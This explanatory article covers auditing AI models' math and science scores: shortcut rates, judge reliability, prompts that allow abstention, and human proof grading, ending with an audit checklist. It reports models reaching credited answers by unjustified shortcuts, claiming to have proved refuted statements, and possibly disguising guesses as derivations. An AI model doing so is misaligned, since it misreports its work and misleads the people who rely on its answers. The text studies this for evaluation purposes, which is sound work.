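In their tests, GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of problems correctly and used a shortcut for 21.0% of those answers, so its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × 0.79, or 38.0%. At those rates, an answer check would accept 481 of 1,000 solutions, including about 101 that used shortcuts.

Many shortcuts end in wrong answers, which don't inflate accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 took a shortcut in 38.2% of all attempts, but in 23.7% of the attempts that reached a right answer. An audit report should give both figures and label them clearly.

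Even with perfect judges, adjusted accuracy would not equal the share of problems with a valid derivation. It would still credit the octagon solution described earlier, in which three miscounts canceled out, because miscounting is an error, not a shortcut. To count valid derivations, an auditor also has to check for errors.

### How much eleven models' scores fell

In an August 2026 study, Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. A panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 voted on whether each solution used a shortcut. The judges did not see the reference answer, so they could not simply treat wrong answers as shortcuts.

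| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut share of right answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
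| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The shortcut share is clearly higher only for the two weakest models, although Ren and colleagues say it grows steeply as models get weaker. GPT-5.2 answered fewer than half as many problems correctly as GPT-5.5, yet its shortcut share was slightly lower.

The adjustment also moves Kimi K3 and Gemini ahead of GPT-5.5. With about 320 solutions per model, sampling error alone is about five points either way on each adjusted figure, so the new order could be due to chance. Gemini also had an advantage in the voting because panel members did not judge their own solutions. Both remaining judges had to agree before a Gemini solution counted as a shortcut, while two votes out of three were enough for GPT-5.5.

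The shortcut rate rose from 2.2% of attempts on textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, because the two harder groups included weak models that did not attempt the textbook problems. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The increase is smaller but still large, so a low shortcut rate on easy problems is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

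Newer model versions usually took fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tested successive versions from three model families on the same 289 problems, using a single judge from another family for each.

| Family | Share of attempts using a shortcut, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

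The rise in shortcuts from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 appeared with every judge tested. But in the main study, the shortcut share among right answers rose much less, from 21.2% to 23.7%, because most of the newer model's shortcuts failed. Its adjusted accuracy fell mainly because it got fewer answers right. An auditor should therefore measure each new version separately and check whether a change in shortcuts affects the credited answers.

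### How far to trust the judges

To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had specialists label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each solution went to one specialist, who did not know which model had written it. The panel agreed with these labels 75% of the time, a modest result because calling every solution clean would have matched them 65% of the time. In mathematics, the panel reached 80%, against 54% for that baseline. In chemistry, it reached 65%, slightly below the baseline's 67%.

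The panel found only 61% of the confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. About 35% of solutions in the labelled sample used shortcuts, so the missed shortcuts outnumbered the false flags. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their shortcut rates are lower bounds. But a model that takes fewer shortcuts has more clean solutions to flag by mistake, so its measured rate could be too high.

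Suppose the panel had the same two error rates for every model. If h is the true share of attempts that use a shortcut, the share it flags is

$$f = 0.61\,h + 0.17\,(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{f - 0.17}{0.44}$$

| Model | Attempts flagged | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | −7% |
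| Kimi K3 | 12.3% | −11% |

Under this assumption, the flagged share is a lower bound on the true rate only when the true rate is above about 30%. The negative rates are impossible, so the assumption must be wrong for at least some models. The panel must be flagging fewer than 17% of clean solutions by Gemini and Kimi K3.

Part of the problem is how Ren and colleagues chose the sample. They used an earlier automatic judge to pick the solutions and deliberately included extra ones it had flagged. The sample therefore overrepresents clean solutions that look suspicious, so the panel's 17% is probably too high for ordinary solutions. It also overrepresents shortcuts that a model can easily spot, so the panel probably finds fewer than 61% of shortcuts in practice. Correcting either figure makes an undercount more likely.

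Ren and colleagues also corrected their estimates for the sampling. Experts had confirmed 63% of the earlier judge's flags and found shortcuts in 21% of the solutions it passed. The correction weighted these rates by how often the judge flagged solutions in the full collection, and it raised the estimates for the three labelled models in every subject. In physics, for example, the estimate rose from about 13% to 22%. In mathematics, it rose from 31% to a reported 37%, though the pooled rates in the paper give about 33%.

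This is good evidence of an undercount for the three labelled models taken together, but not for each model separately. It assumes that solutions the judge passed contain shortcuts equally often whichever model wrote them. If the same rates held for the textbook problems, over a fifth of those solutions would have used shortcuts, which is hard to believe. Experts labelled none of Kimi K3's solutions, so its 12.3% could be too high or too low.

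An auditor can avoid most of this uncertainty by having experts label the model under test. Suppose a model gives 500 right answers to 1,000 problems, and an automatic judge flags 100 of them. Experts read 50 flagged solutions and confirm 35 shortcuts, then read 50 of the 400 unflagged ones and find 5. The estimated number of shortcuts is

$$100 \times \frac{35}{50} + 400 \times \frac{5}{50} = 110$$

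The shortcut share is therefore 22%, and the adjusted accuracy is 39%. Experts found 40 shortcuts in the 100 solutions they read, but that raw 40% is too high because half of those solutions came from the flagged group. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged solutions, where finding 5 shortcuts in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Most of any extra reading should therefore go there.

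### Forbidding shortcuts and allowing abstention

Ren and colleagues also gave the three panel models hard problems under a standard prompt and four stricter ones. Each stricter prompt let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
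| Requires proof that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explains the grading rule and when enumeration is allowed | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires a plan, then a label on each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the last prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4. The other 4.8 points came from shortcuts that no longer earned credit. Ren and colleagues infer that most of the lost score did not reflect an ability to derive the answers, because a model with that ability should have used it once shortcuts were forbidden.

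The totals fit that explanation, but they would look similar if the models had started deriving some answers they used to guess and given up on others they used to derive. Both changes happened on parts of the test. Adjusted accuracy on contest mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required a proof of uniqueness. In physics, where few shortcuts had earned credit, it fell from 26.7% to 20.9% under the strictest prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for most of the overall loss, dropping from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini lost less than a point. Comparing each problem's result under both prompts would show how often each change occurred.

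The standard prompt also gave no option to abstain, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of allowing abstention from that of forbidding shortcuts. An auditor should add a run that allows abstention and says nothing about shortcuts. The strict prompts may also have led the models to disguise guesses as derivations, and judges that already miss many shortcuts would not reliably detect this. The experiment does show that a large part of a score can depend on whether a model is allowed to decline to answer.

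### Proofs graded by people

Human graders can look for any kind of flaw, including errors that adjusted accuracy misses. *The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs by six models, which 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists marked as correct or incorrect. For 112 contest problems with final answers, its researchers had people check the derivations of solutions with correct answers, which allows a direct comparison of answers and proofs on the same problems.

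Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy when graded only on their final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30% and fell to 59.5%. Roughly three in ten of o3's right answers therefore had no valid proof.

Human graders make mistakes too. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader would be wrong about 5% of the time. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and both are likely to miss the subtlest errors, so the real error rate may be higher.

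Harder tests can reveal larger differences. Mang and colleagues also tried other models on the same 32 questions, which they had chosen to invite unsound solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. GPT-5 got only four more answers right than o4-mini, but it had 25 sound solutions to o4-mini's 13.

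Luong and colleagues tested the same models on 400 short-answer problems and on IMO-ProofBench, where human experts graded the proofs.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

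The answer and proof columns use different problems, so subtracting a model's proof score from its answer score does not show what share of its answers came from shortcuts. Comparing two models across both columns is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 were almost equal on short answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points on basic proofs. A buyer who needed proofs and chose o4-mini over o3 for its higher answer score would have picked the model that was weaker at proofs.

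An earlier test shows how large the gap between answer scores and proof scores once was. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade eleven models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times. The best model earned 30% of the points. Seven earned less than 5%, with one perfect solution among their 168 attempts. At the time, leading models already matched top human contestants on tests that grade only answers.

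One of QwQ's mistakes suggests that training on final answers affected how it wrote proofs. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. QwQ correctly found that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single final answer.

Ren and colleagues also cite IneqMath, a 2025 test on inequalities, in which even the best models' accuracy fell substantially when graders checked every step. Studies disagree about whether the gap between right answers and right reasoning narrows as models improve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a smaller gap in the best and largest models, and contrasted this with a 2024 study in which the gap grew with model size. An auditor therefore can't assume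 that a larger model's answers are better supported by its reasoning.

### Late-2026 models

In the 2025 olympiad test, models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but that has changed for at least one leading model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv, in which models try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. One such statement is that a particular kind of group exists in which exactly one in 17 ordered pairs of elements commutes. Since the statements are false, any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge does not have to check the mathematics.

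On the August 2026 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a companion set with final answers, it presented every wrong answer as a guess. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, still sometimes claimed to have proved false statements. These results show that GPT-6.1 Sol reports its failures, which makes an audit easier, but not that its claimed proofs are valid. An auditor should include true statements among the false ones, because a model could otherwise pass by never claiming a proof, and should not count right answers that the model labels as guesses.

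In First Proof's third batch, the newest human grading of research proofs, about thirty experts graded anonymous proofs. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that every submission from a system built on Kimi K3 had major errors, and that reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro. In the study by Ren and colleagues, however, Kimi K3 had the highest adjusted accuracy, far above the standard GPT-5.2. These results do not contradict each other, because First Proof used different software and much harder problems. But a high adjusted accuracy on short-answer questions is poor evidence that a model can write research proofs.

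The scoring also changed in the third batch. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. This gives a system a reason to abstain, which ordinary answer scoring does not. A proof with minor, easily fixed errors could still count as correct, so a score of nine out of ten may include flawed proofs. Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, GPT-6 Astra's seven successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

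A score also depends on the amount of search. ProofCouncil combines GPT-6 Astra with several other models and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o4-mini's success rate rose from 26% to 47% when it wrote eight proofs per problem and compared them in pairs to choose one. The proofs behind those higher scores can be valid, but the scores measure the whole system at its budget, not just the model.

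Where people cannot read every proof, they can check the automatic grader. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), olympiad medalists reviewed 50 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had graded and agreed with 48 of its verdicts on whether the problem was solved. However, a sample this small is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The auditor also needs to know how many of the disagreements were invalid proofs that the grader accepted, since only those inflate the score.

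### An audit checklist

1. Write down what the score counts: right answers, proofs accepted by a model, or proofs accepted by people. Record the number of attempts, the selection method, the tools and the cost.
2. Choose problems at the difficulty where people will use the model, and published after its training data ended. Include problems that begin "prove that" if the model is meant to write proofs.
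3. Save every solution, including wrong answers and abstentions. Run the test again with permission to abstain, and then with shortcuts forbidden.
4. Have experts read a random sample of right answers without knowing which model wrote them. About 250 solutions will estimate a shortcut share near 20% to within five points, and about 60 will do so to within ten.
5. Ask the experts to mark shortcuts and invalid derivations separately. Have two people mark some of the same solutions, and report how often they agree.
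6. If an automatic judge helps, use a different model family from the one under test. Have experts check both flagged and unflagged solutions, and weight the results by the size of each group.
7. Report accuracy, the shortcut share, adjusted accuracy and the share of valid derivations, with their margins of error. Do not call a shortcut rate a lower bound unless experts have checked this model's unflagged solutions.
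8. Include some false statements among the true ones, and count how often the model claims to have proved them.
9. Repeat the audit for each new version, with the same problems, prompts and judges for both versions. Add fresh problems too, in case the newer model has seen the old ones.
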